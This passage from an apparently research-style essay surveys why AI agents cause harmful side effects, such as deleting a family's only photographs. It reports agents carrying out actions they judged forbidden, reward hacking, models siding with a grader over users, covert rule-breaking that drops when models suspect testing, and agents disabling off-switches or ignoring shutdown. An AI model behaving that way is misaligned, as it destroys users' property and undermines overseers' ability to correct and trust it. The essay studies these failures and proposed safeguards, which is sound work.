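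SABench also depends on an assumption about what an assistant may do without asking. For example, it counts telling the guests that a meeting has moved as a side effect, though many people would expect an assistant to tell them. Three people checked a sample of the program's decisions. They agreed with it on 72 of the 78 changes on which they had a clear majority view, but thought the agent needed to ask in only 10 of 13 ambiguous tasks. So some of the measured damage reflects disagreement about how much initiative an assistant should take, as critics of the idea of a single common sense would expect.

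The results offer less support to the view that agents go wrong because they lack a good model of the world. An agent without such a model might lose track of how objects are linked, as in a series of meetings or a ticket connected to an email. Side effects were about twice as common in tasks with linked objects, but the whole difference comes from the ambiguous tasks. On the other tasks, the published figures imply side effects in about 8% of runs with linked objects and 9% of runs without them. Links between objects mainly made the models less likely to ask which object the user meant, even though they had been instructed to ask whenever a request was ambiguous.

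Newer models still do damage. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as checking a bill or planning a trip, in folders full of messy and conflicting files. Most tasks have safety checks as well as checks that the work is correct. For example, an agent that replies to a clinic must not offer a time that clashes with a school run. The agents failed at least one safety check in 17.1% of 84,600 attempts, and in 11.2% of the attempts where all the work was correct.

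| Model | Attempts that passed every check | Failed a safety check | Failed one although the work was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 19.9% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

Weaker models generally failed more safety checks, which gives some reason to hope that this kind of damage will become rarer as models improve. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon passed almost the same share of tasks, and Gemini was more than three times as likely to fail a safety check when its work was correct. Similarly, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each met about 88% of goals on SABench, but GPT-5.4 had side effects in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek in 23.9%. Someone who chooses an assistant by how many tasks it completes could therefore easily pick a careless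 one.

In ShellBench, Koc and colleagues ran the models through five harnesses, the programs that let a model read files and take actions, and the average rate of safety failures varied only from 16.1% to 18.1%. This does not contradict Crane, whose main complaint was about permissions and backups.

ShellBench's safety figures are uncertain because another language model did most of the grading. When people rechecked a sample of its safety verdicts, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails. The true failure rate could be higher or lower than 17.1%, because passes are presumably much more common than fails, and even a small share of wrong passes could outnumber the wrong fails. Koc and colleagues also did not measure how serious the failures were.

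### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Neither benchmark records what a model judged before it acted, so neither can show how much of the damage comes from the judgement-action gap. Some of ShellBench's most common failures look more like failures to notice a problem. In one task, the agent's plan for the day has to cover collecting a child from school between 3:45 and 4:10 pm, and the plan failed this check in 646 of 846 attempts. In another, 340 of 846 attempts failed a check against recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or the release of charges from the wrong month. An agent that leaves the school pickup out of its plan has probably missed the problem, as models missed the need to bring the car to the car wash. Better recognition would prevent such mistakes, but it would not help an agent that recognises the problem and carries on.

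There is evidence that some agents recognise a problem and carry on anyway. Li, Fung and colleagues cite ODCV-Bench, a test that puts agents under pressure to hit a target. Some agents in that test recognised that they were violating a constraint and went ahead. Some models in Wu and colleagues' test likewise recognised that a request was impossible but still supplied a plan. These models had at least stated the problem, which is better evidence that they recognised it than an apology written after the damage.

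A model that does well on one safety test may not do well on another. Li, Fung and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks, which covered harmful requests, instructions hidden in web pages or emails, and misuse of a stated goal. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the four benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.10, no better than unrelated rankings would give. The sample is small, but the result suggests that recognising an attack, refusing a harmful request and keeping to a constraint under pressure may be largely separate skills.

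### The same case as a question and as a choice

To separate noticing from acting, researchers can put the same case to a model twice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, did this in a simulated workspace with policies about matters such as consent, approval and how long to keep data. A case like the family's would work as follows:

1. The policy forbids deleting files that have no backup, and the facts state that the photographs have none. The delete command would work, but the policy rules it out.
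2. In the judgement version, the model must say whether to ALLOW or BLOCK the deletion.
3. In the action version, the model has the same facts and must choose its next command from a list that includes the deletion. Nobody asks whether the deletion is allowed.

The researchers did not let the models run anything. They compared log-probabilities:

judgement score = log P(ALLOW) − log P(BLOCK)

action score = log P(forbidden command) − log P(all the alternatives together)

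They corrected the log-probability of each command for its length. A model shows the gap if its judgement score is below zero, meaning it would block the command, but its action score is above zero, meaning it prefers the command anyway. This happened in 16 of 60 cases for Qwen3-32B, 35 for Mistral-Small-3.2 and all 60 for Gemma3-27B.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the models lose information about the policy by the time they choose a command. They trained probes on activations from the judgement version to distinguish permitted from forbidden actions, then applied them unchanged to the action version. The probes still worked fairly well on kinds of policy they weren't trained on, with AUCs between 0.76 and 0.88. These results are from each model's best layer, so they are slightly inflated. But they suggest that the models' activations still contained information about whether an action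 was forbidden when the models preferred the forbidden action.

The researchers then tested whether the models used this information. For each model, they calculated which change to its activations would push the verdict most strongly towards BLOCK, and which would push the choice most strongly away from the forbidden command. They averaged these over many cases to get a judgement direction and an action direction. Finally, they added each direction, at the same length, to the activations in the 60 new cases. In this table, a positive number means a shift towards safety:

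| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma3-27B | Mistral-Small-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement direction: effect on the verdict | 0.88 | 42.7 | 6.5 |
| Judgement direction: effect on the choice | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| Action direction: effect on the choice | 0.095 | 0.046 | 0.064 |
| The word BLOCK instead of ALLOW in the prompt: effect on the choice | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.152 |

The first row uses a different scale from the others, so the useful comparison is between the second and third rows. The judgement direction had 1% to 4% as much effect on the choice as the action direction. In Gemma, the judgement direction changed the verdict a great deal but moved the choice very slightly the wrong way.

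This comparison favours the action direction, because the researchers built it to change the score they were measuring. In a second, fairer test, they put the verdict and the choice of command in one continuous text, with the words "Safety judgment: BLOCK" before the choice. They changed the model's state just before the word BLOCK but left the word itself in place. The judgement direction again strongly affected the model's verdict, but its effect on the later choice was indistinguishable from that of a random direction.

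The result also holds when more than one direction is compared. Chen and colleagues found that the 16 most important directions for judging and the 16 most important for acting overlapped by only 2.5% in one layer of Qwen. Two sets of judgement directions calculated from different halves of the data overlapped by about 53% on average, so noise cannot explain most of the difference.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can contain the information behind a correct verdict while that information has little control over its choice. How far this applies to real assistants is less clear. The three models have between 24 and 32 billion parameters and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The tools were simulated, and the models had to choose without reasoning first. The forbidden command was also the one that would have completed the task if the policy had allowed it, so Gemma's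 score of 60 out of 60 may partly reflect an immediate preference for completing the task. Even the action direction moved the scores by less than 0.1, and the scores do not show how often a model would have switched to another command.

Chen and colleagues also measured compliance with a stated policy. A model that blocks a deletion because the policy forbids it is applying a rule, but the family's assistant would have to recognise without a rule that the photographs matter. The link between judgement and action might be weaker there, because the text contains no policy stating what to avoid. It might also be stronger, because people write about regretting lost photographs much more often than they mention a made-up retention policy. Nobody has repeated the experiment with such cases.

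### When the verdict is in writing

The last row of the table complicates the paper's title. When the researchers wrote BLOCK instead of ALLOW in the prompt, all three models shifted away from the forbidden command by more than the action direction had moved them. A verdict can therefore influence what these models do, as long as it is in the text they are working from.

Another experiment supports this. Chen and colleagues replaced the model's state just before the verdict with the state from a matching case with the opposite policy. In Mistral, 10 of 120 such swaps changed the verdict from one word to the other, and the choice of command then moved by 0.135 in the same direction. When the word stayed the same, the choice hardly moved. Ten cases are few, and the verdict almost never changed in the other two models. But the pattern makes sense for a system that writes one word at a time,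 since each new word depends on all the text before it.

If this holds more widely, an agent that writes down whether a command is acceptable before running it should be safer than one that does not. It would not be completely safe, because some of the models in Wu and colleagues' test supplied the plan even after writing down the problem. The judgement also has to come before the action. An agent that writes "I deleted the only copy and should have asked" has judged correctly, but too late to prevent the loss.

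The effect of written verdicts also complicates attempts to measure the gap by asking an agent what it thinks of its next step. The answer becomes part of the agent's text and may change what it does, so an agent that behaves well after the question might not have done so without it.

### What else the model may be trying to achieve

One possible explanation for the gap is a weak link between judgement and action. Another is that the model uses its knowledge of what people want effectively, but in pursuit of a different goal, as a con man does.

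METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported similar behaviour in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Some models cheated on tasks to get higher scores and, when asked, said that the user would not want this. The models could tell what the user wanted, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the cheating. But the question came after the cheating and drew attention to it, so the answers, like the Replit agent's confession, do not prove that the models had judged it wrong beforehand.

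Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested motive more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a single reinforcement learning run and taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward.

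This is better evidence about motive than a confession, because the researchers controlled what the model believed each party wanted. If the model had only been confused about people's wishes, it would have had little reason to side with the grader more often as training went on. But the run included no safety training, and the researchers had to teach the models about the conflict. The study therefore shows what reinforcement learning can do to a model's priorities, but it does not measure how often a released assistant puts a grader before its user.

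The study gives some support to both optimists and pessimists. Barnett and colleagues argued that developers get what they train for, and the later versions of o3 seem to have learned what the training rewarded. But the training rewarded high scores, which are only a proxy for what users want. Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano worry about the difference between the two, and the study supports them more than the deletions do, since most of the deletions look like blunders rather than the pursuit of a goal. It does not support their more extreme fears, because a preference for pleasing the grader is very different from a plan to take over the world. Developers can also change the training process that produced this preference.

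An agent whose judgement is only weakly linked to its actions should break rules about as often whether or not it gains by doing so, while an agent that wants a high score should break them mainly when this raises its score. The existing experiments do not clearly separate these two explanations. Chen and colleagues' cases had no score to win, which suggests a weak link, but the forbidden command would have completed the task, and developers generally reward models for completing tasks.

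### How to tell whether the gap is closing

If newer agents delete fewer irreplaceable files, they may be noticing more, acting on what they notice, or becoming reluctant to delete anything. To tell these apart, researchers could record what an agent does on a realistic disk. They could then show a separate copy of the same model the situation just before each deletion and ask whether the deletion would be wrong, which keeps the question out of the working agent's text.

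Suppose researchers test an older and a newer agent on 100 tasks in which the obvious deletion would destroy the only copy of something. The results might be as follows, with invented numbers:

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the deletion acceptable and carried it out | 40 | 5 |
| Judged it wrong and carried it out | 30 | 19 |
| Judged it wrong and held back | 30 | 76 |
| Share of deletions judged wrong but carried out | 50% | 20% |

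The newer agent does less damage, with 24 deletions instead of 70, and its gap has shrunk from 50% to 20%. But the gap now accounts for most of its remaining damage, because the agent almost always recognises the problem. Incidents in which an agent recognised the problem and went ahead anyway could therefore become a larger share of all incidents even as agents get safer.

The same agents should also do tasks in which a backup exists, because an agent that never deletes anything would have no gap. Researchers could also repeat Chen and colleagues' intervention on newer models. If changing a model's internal judgement from "acceptable" to "wrong" made it hold back, and the reverse change made it go ahead, the judgement would be controlling the action. A model that had just become more cautious would hold back in both cases.

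Finally, the improvement would have to hold when the agent has no reason to expect grading, since an agent that mainly pursues a high score may be careful only when it expects to be graded.

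## Methods proposed for building the judgement

Hand-written logic, world models and Delphi's moral examples are mainly meant to give a machine the knowledge it needs to judge outcomes. Researchers have also proposed ways to shape how the machine uses that knowledge, or to limit the damage when it doesn't know enough. They would penalise it for changes the task doesn't require, train it on written principles, or make it unsure what people want so that it asks.

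### Penalising unnecessary changes

An agent that has to remove a computer virus should not delete the owner's files in the process. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) aim to prevent such side effects without listing everything worth keeping. They compare two tasks. In one, an agent must cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, it must make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both kinds of breakage are irreversible, but the agent can still cross the room without breaking the vase.

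Their agent therefore receives

total reward = task reward − β × d

where d measures how far the agent has changed the world and β is a weight that the designers choose. For d they propose relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; s) − R(c; s), 0), summed over all states s in S

Here c is the current state, and s′ is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. In the simplest version, R(x; s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't.

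Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some auxiliary goals and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty

Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of goal i the agent could still achieve after taking action a in state s, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is another weight.

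Suppose a robot can stand in ten places in a room and the vase is either whole or broken, which makes 20 states. If the robot breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the ten states with a whole vase, so d = 10/20 = 0.5. If it walks round, it can still reach all 20, so d = 0. For the other method, suppose that the designers have picked three auxiliary goals at random, and treat each route as a single action. The values are invented:

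| | Do nothing | Walk round | Break the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Goal 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Goal 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Total change | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Penalty (change divided by 20) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

If the shortcut earns a task reward of 0.9 and the longer route 0.8, a robot with no penalty takes the shortcut and breaks the vase. Relative reachability with β = 1 subtracts 0.5 from the shortcut, leaving 0.4, and leaves the longer route at 0.8. With attainable utility preservation and λ = 0.67, the default value used by Turner and colleagues, the shortcut is worth 0.53 and the longer route 0.77. With either penalty, the robot goes round the vase. If an omelette is worth 1 and breaking the eggs also incurs a penalty of 0.5, the agent will still cook, because the remaining 0.5 is more than the 0 it would get for doing nothing.

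Goal 3 becomes easier once the vase is out of the way, and attainable utility preservation counts this as a change too. Turner and colleagues penalised gains because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its own off-switch, which would make it better able to pursue almost any goal.

Neither formula contains any information about what people value, yet both worked in small simulated grid worlds. In Turner and colleagues' tests, five random goals were enough. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later reported good results with a single random goal in much larger simulated worlds. The formulas probably work because breaking things interferes with many goals at once, including people's.

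The choice of comparison caused much of the trouble. Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent that compared the world with its starting state would take a dish of sushi off a restaurant's conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. Other agents compared the world with one in which they had never acted. They rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward, then put the vase back to be smashed, because it would have broken without them. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems. But if a car is on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash that would spill any coffee inside, so an agent driving the car would not be penalised for spilling it.

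The delay before an effect also matters. One version of Turner and colleagues' agent compared outcomes only one step ahead, and it disabled its off-switch because the shutdown this prevented would have come later. In their tests, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, because finishing ended its ability to pursue any auxiliary goal. *RLVP* (2026) describes a similar "inaction trap" in more recent training, where task success fell to zero in every run that had a penalty for bad steps and no reward for finishing.

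For a family's computer, the bigger weakness is that the penalties do not distinguish between losing something valuable and losing something worthless. Error logs can be just as irreplaceable as photographs that take up the same ninety gigabytes. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about, but learning those weights from people brings back the problem of value identification. They also note that their exact formula is unworkable outside such toy worlds because it compares every pair of states.

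### Inferring preferences from how people left a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) looks for missing information about people's values in their surroundings, which they have already arranged to suit themselves. If a vase is still whole after its owner, Alice, has been walking around the room for months, she has probably been avoiding it.

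Their algorithm looks for the preferences θ that make the observed state most likely:

θ* = the θ that maximises p(state | θ)

The method calculates p by adding up the probabilities of all the ways Alice could have acted that would have left the room as it is. It then adds the inferred preferences to the task the robot was given.

A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose Alice either cares about the vase and always walks round it, or doesn't care and breaks it half the times she crosses the room. The robot starts out thinking these equally likely. If she has crossed three times and the vase is whole, then

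P(she cares | whole) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5³) = 0.89

The method can also allow side effects that people want. In one test, Alice had used up one battery running a toy train. The robot inferred that she wanted the train to run and put in the other battery, whereas agents with the older penalties treated using the battery as damage.

But if the vase stands in a corner that Alice never had reason to enter, it will be intact whether or not she cares about it. The probability stays at 0.5, and the robot learns nothing. Shah and colleagues tested this case. Given Alice's starting position, the robot inferred that she would never have gone near the vase, then broke it on the way to its goal.

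The same difficulty applies to the family's disk. If the mother has cleared it several times when it was full and kept the photographs each time, she probably wants them. But if she has never cleared it, the photographs, like the installers from 2014, are still there only because nobody has deleted anything. The most precious files may be the ones nobody has touched for years, and those leave the least evidence that anyone wants them.

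Shah and colleagues gave the robot hand-coded features and exact knowledge of how its world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaced much of this with neural networks that simulate backwards in time from what the robot observes, and tested them on simulated robots. According to the paper, such information cannot completely replace reward. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) uses a person's past actions instead of a single scene. Its system first writes down the preference, for example "wash fruit before eating", and then plans accordingly. A user could at least read and correct that sentence before the system acted.

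### Training agents on what their tools do

Researchers have largely abandoned penalties on every reachable state, but they now apply the idea of controlling side effects to the tools that language models use. An agent on a computer changes the world through a limited set of commands, and people can label each command with what it does.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office from such commands, with these four labels:

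| Effect | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Work out the date of "next Friday" | Skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Move a meeting | Read what it will change first |
| Destructive | Delete an event, send an email, pay | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Sending an email counts as destructive because nobody can make the recipient forget it. The labels let a program replay all of an agent's actions and check them against the rules, so no person or language model has to grade them.

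They trained small models on thousands of correct examples, with the rules written in the instructions. These are the main results for a model with four billion parameters:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar kinds of office task | 53% | 99% |
| Success with new kinds of task and irrelevant tools added | 52% | 81% |
| Success in an online shop with unfamiliar tools | 74% | 83% |
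| Unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds in 547 shop tasks | 7 | 24 |
| Success when a name matched two contacts | 0% | 0% |

Training worked well in the office. Before it, the model had made 94 deletions, messages and other destructive calls without confirmation in 498 familiar tasks, despite an instruction to ask first. But the habit of confirming did not transfer well to the shop, where the trained model got more done and was less careful about money. Kovalenko and Redchych suspect that the model had learned to associate confirming with the names of the office tools. When they put the labels into the tool descriptions and varied the names, unconfirmed calls fell from 24 to 19, too small a change to rule out chance.

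The last row matters most for common-sense judgement. In these tasks, the user gave a first name shared by two contacts, and the agent had to ask which one was meant before changing anything. None of the ten versions that Kovalenko and Redchych compared learned to do this. One invited the wrong person to 22 of 45 meetings, about as many as guessing would produce. Kovalenko and Redchych had told every version to ask when information was missing, and had trained some of them against guessing. The instruction did not help because an agent has to recognise that "Anna" is ambiguous before the instruction applies. SABench's ambiguous requests also caused far more damage than its other traps.

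Extra caution reduced task completion here too. A version trained to prefer good actions over bad ones made only five unconfirmed calls in the shop, but its completion rate was 17 percentage points lower than that of a comparable model without that training. All these models are small, so the failure to ask about contacts may not occur in the leading models of late 2026.

Labels alone do not seem to change behaviour. In a second study, *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) added labels to the descriptions of 128 functions and tested eight models, including Claude Haiku 5.5. No model improved or got worse by more than chance would explain. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. Nobody had told the models to use the labels, so an explicit instruction might have had more effect.

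Writing the labels also takes judgement. Two people and two Claude models labelled functions as destructive or not, and all four agreed on 38 of the 49 that change anything. Both models labelled overwriting a file's contents as destructive, but neither person did. The models' label fits cases where the overwritten file was the only copy of something important, such as a will.

Software outside the model can enforce labels regardless of the model's own judgement. *POLAR* (2026) scores how far an action can be undone. An action with an exact inverse can keep its full score, one that can only be partly compensated gets less, and one that permanently uses something up gets zero. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation for language-model agents by having weaker models compare each proposed action with a cautious default.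 Their software increases the penalty after each mistake, so it works best when the user can tolerate the first mistake.

### Training on principles and the reasons for them

Anthropic and OpenAI each write a document describing how their models should behave and use it in training. Unlike a rule in a model's instructions, this training should affect what the model does even when nobody mentions a principle from the document.

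According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to produce much of the training material for later models. It writes conversations in which the constitution might matter, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of separate principles, while the 2026 version explains the reasons for them.

Anthropic gives two reasons for relying mostly on judgement. It thinks Claude is capable enough to be trusted, like an experienced professional, to work without a checklist. It also thinks a model trained on narrow rules can learn the wrong lesson about itself. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it is the kind of assistant that protects itself first, and act that way elsewhere. Similarly, an assistant trained to ask before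 every deletion could learn that its job is to avoid blame, and bury its one question about deleting photographs among forty about temporary files.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) discusses a case very close to the family's, in which a user asks for a tidier desktop and the assistant deletes all the files. Under the Spec, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents have to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects. Krakovna and colleagues wanted the same behaviour from their formula.

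To get models to apply such a document, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024:

1. Developers give a model a request together with the relevant part of the policy, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it answers.
2. A second model, which also has the policy, selects the good examples.
3. Developers remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
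4. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that the second model judges to follow the policy.

There is some reason to expect deliberative alignment to narrow the judgement-action gap. It trains the model to write out its reasoning before it acts, and Chen and colleagues found that a verdict influenced a model's choice of command when the verdict was in the text.

The clearest measurement comes from September 2025, when Apollo Research and OpenAI used the method to train models against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across a wide range of unfamiliar tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. However, the models often mentioned in their reasoning that somebody might be testing them, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert actions, so the improvement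 may be smaller in ordinary use. The training also concerned honesty, so it may not prevent harmful actions that an assistant takes openly, such as deleting photographs.

Evidence on Anthropic's approach is less direct. In Kovalenko and Redchych's November study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed fewer conversations than Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small model trained to use tools, but it made 17 unrequested destructive calls in 200 conversations, against 48 for the small model. Anthropic's constitution may have contributed to this difference, but so may the many other differences between the two models. To find out whether the reasons help, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on the principles with their reasons and another on the bare rules, then compare them in situations that were not in either copy's training. Anthropic's announcement reports no such comparison.

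The main objection is that judgement is harder to predict and check than rules. If an assistant has a rule against permanently deleting a file without permission, an auditor can search its log for deletions and check that permission came before each one. If the assistant must use good judgement instead, the auditor has to decide whether each file mattered, and a second auditor may disagree. A user also cannot know in advance what the assistant will do with a folder called "misc".

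Anthropic accepts that judgement comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor Yuval Shany agrees that many parts of Claude's constitution offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, but thinks its definitions, examples and ranked priorities still give people concrete help in interpreting what Claude does. They help an outsider argue that a decision was wrong, but not predict what Claude will decide.

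Anthropic also says it would prefer a rule in some cases, such as when mistakes would be very harmful or a model's judgement may not be robust enough. Permanently deleting somebody's own files seems to meet both conditions. A narrow rule for such deletions, with judgement for everything else, would therefore fit Anthropic's reasoning.

### Asking when unsure

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the standard way of building AI is mistaken because it gives machines a fixed goal. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what they are, and learn about them from what people do. A machine that is unsure of its goal can treat a person reaching for its off switch as evidence that it is about to do something wrong, whereas a machine that is certain has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

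Russell and colleagues showed mathematically why such a machine would defer. Let U be how good an action would really be for the person, with 0 for doing nothing. If the person knows U and allows the action only when it is positive, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Letting the person decide has an expected value at least as high as that of the machine's best choice on its own, as long as the person judges correctly and asking them does not itself reduce the value.

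In practice, asking takes time. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the photographs have a backup. Deleting them is worth +10 if it is right and −1,000 if it is wrong, and a question costs 1:

delete = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91

ask = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8

Leaving the folder alone is worth 0, so the assistant should ask. With these numbers, asking is better than deleting whenever the chance of a missing backup is above 0.1%. For temporary files, a mistaken deletion might mean a loss of only 2, so a 10% chance of error gives an expected loss of 0.2, which is too small to justify a question. The calculation avoids the many pointless questions that a simple rule would produce.

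It goes wrong when its assumptions do:

| Situation | Delete | Leave | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure of a backup, and the mother answers correctly | −91 | 0 | 8 |
| The same, but she wrongly clicks "yes" one time in five when there is no backup | −91 | 0 | −12 |
| 99.99% sure of a backup, and she answers correctly | 9.9 | 0 | 9.0 |

In the second case, asking is worse than leaving the folder alone, because she might approve the deletion without reading the question. The third case is the best-known objection to Russell's proposal. The assistant is so confident in its judgement that it calculates that asking would waste her time. If it is wrong and there is no backup, it destroys the photographs even though it followed the method correctly.

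The AI safety researcher Ryan Carey made this objection formally in 2018, showing that a machine with a mistaken model of human preferences may ignore an instruction to shut down. Designers could respond by never letting the machine rule out any preference completely, but in this example any doubt below 0.1% still leads to deletion.

Overconfidence is a realistic worry, because many of the models in Nguyen and colleagues' survey were almost certain of nearly every answer. An assistant that used similar probabilities in Russell's calculation would seldom ask.

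Other methods that use uncertainty have related limits. In inverse reward design, which Krakovna and colleagues discuss, the machine treats its stated goal as a clue to what people want and considers other goals that would have fitted its training equally well. If the assistant had trained only on computers without photographs, "free up space" would fit both "delete anything large" and "delete only what nobody wants", so the assistant should be careful when it first finds photographs. But the method assumes that the stated goal was right during training. In quantilization, which they also discuss, an agent picks one of the better actions instead of always taking the best. This should help with Yudkowsky's worry about a search that finds mistakes in the scoring, but a plan that scores well without scoring highest can still delete the wrong folder.

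Nobody has fully built Russell's proposal into a leading assistant, so the evidence concerns only whether current models ask questions and use the answers. CAREFUL-Bench extends a benchmark in which a scripted user normally never replies to questions, so a model that stops to ask fails. When Kovalenko and Redchych added a user who answers, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 4.4 percentage points more conversations. In the 101 conversations where the user replied at least once, its successes rose from 11 to 29. Qwen3-8B also asked often but gained nothing, partly because it frequently failed to act on the answer.

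The models mostly asked what the user meant, and almost never asked for permission. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive action, Haiku finished only six with a confirmation before every such action, and no other model finished more than one that way. These counts overstate how reckless the models are, because the user had usually requested the action. A person who asks an assistant to post a message does not want to be asked to confirm it. A better test would count how often models ask before taking destructive actions the user has not requested, such as deleting photographs to free up space.

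### The three methods on the family's disk

When the mother asks for more disk space, each method could save the photographs, but for a different reason:

| Method | Why the assistant spares the photographs | When it would still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising side effects | Nobody can undo the deletion | The reward for freeing space outweighs the penalty |
| Training on principles | It recognises that she would mind losing them | It doesn't connect the principle with this folder |
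| Deferring under uncertainty | It isn't sure enough to risk such a loss | It is wrongly sure that there is a backup |

The methods give different results as the circumstances change. If the large folder contains old error logs, a strong penalty makes the assistant keep them, a well-trained model deletes them, and an uncertain one may ask an unnecessary question. If the husband in the bitter divorce wants the only copies of the photographs deleted, deferring to the user won't protect them, because he will say yes. A penalty might happen to protect them, but it would also stop him from deleting pictures that were his alone. Only the principles address why the deletion is wrong, which is that it would deprive his wife of something she treasures.

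The methods can also support one another. All of them would lead the assistant to move the photographs to an external drive, which frees the space, destroys nothing and is easy to reverse. Because a mistake would then do little harm, the assistant has less need to be certain or to interrupt the user. Moving them to the recycle bin would be just as easy to reverse, but it wouldn't free any space until somebody emptied the bin.

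These methods don't help much if the assistant has its facts wrong, as Claude apparently did about Nick Davidov's folder. A label on the delete command would still require the assistant to ask first, whatever it believed about the folder. But if it mistook the family's folder for an empty one, it would describe the folder as empty when it asked. The software that runs the command would therefore have to measure the folder and add to the question that it contains 90 gigabytes of photographs.
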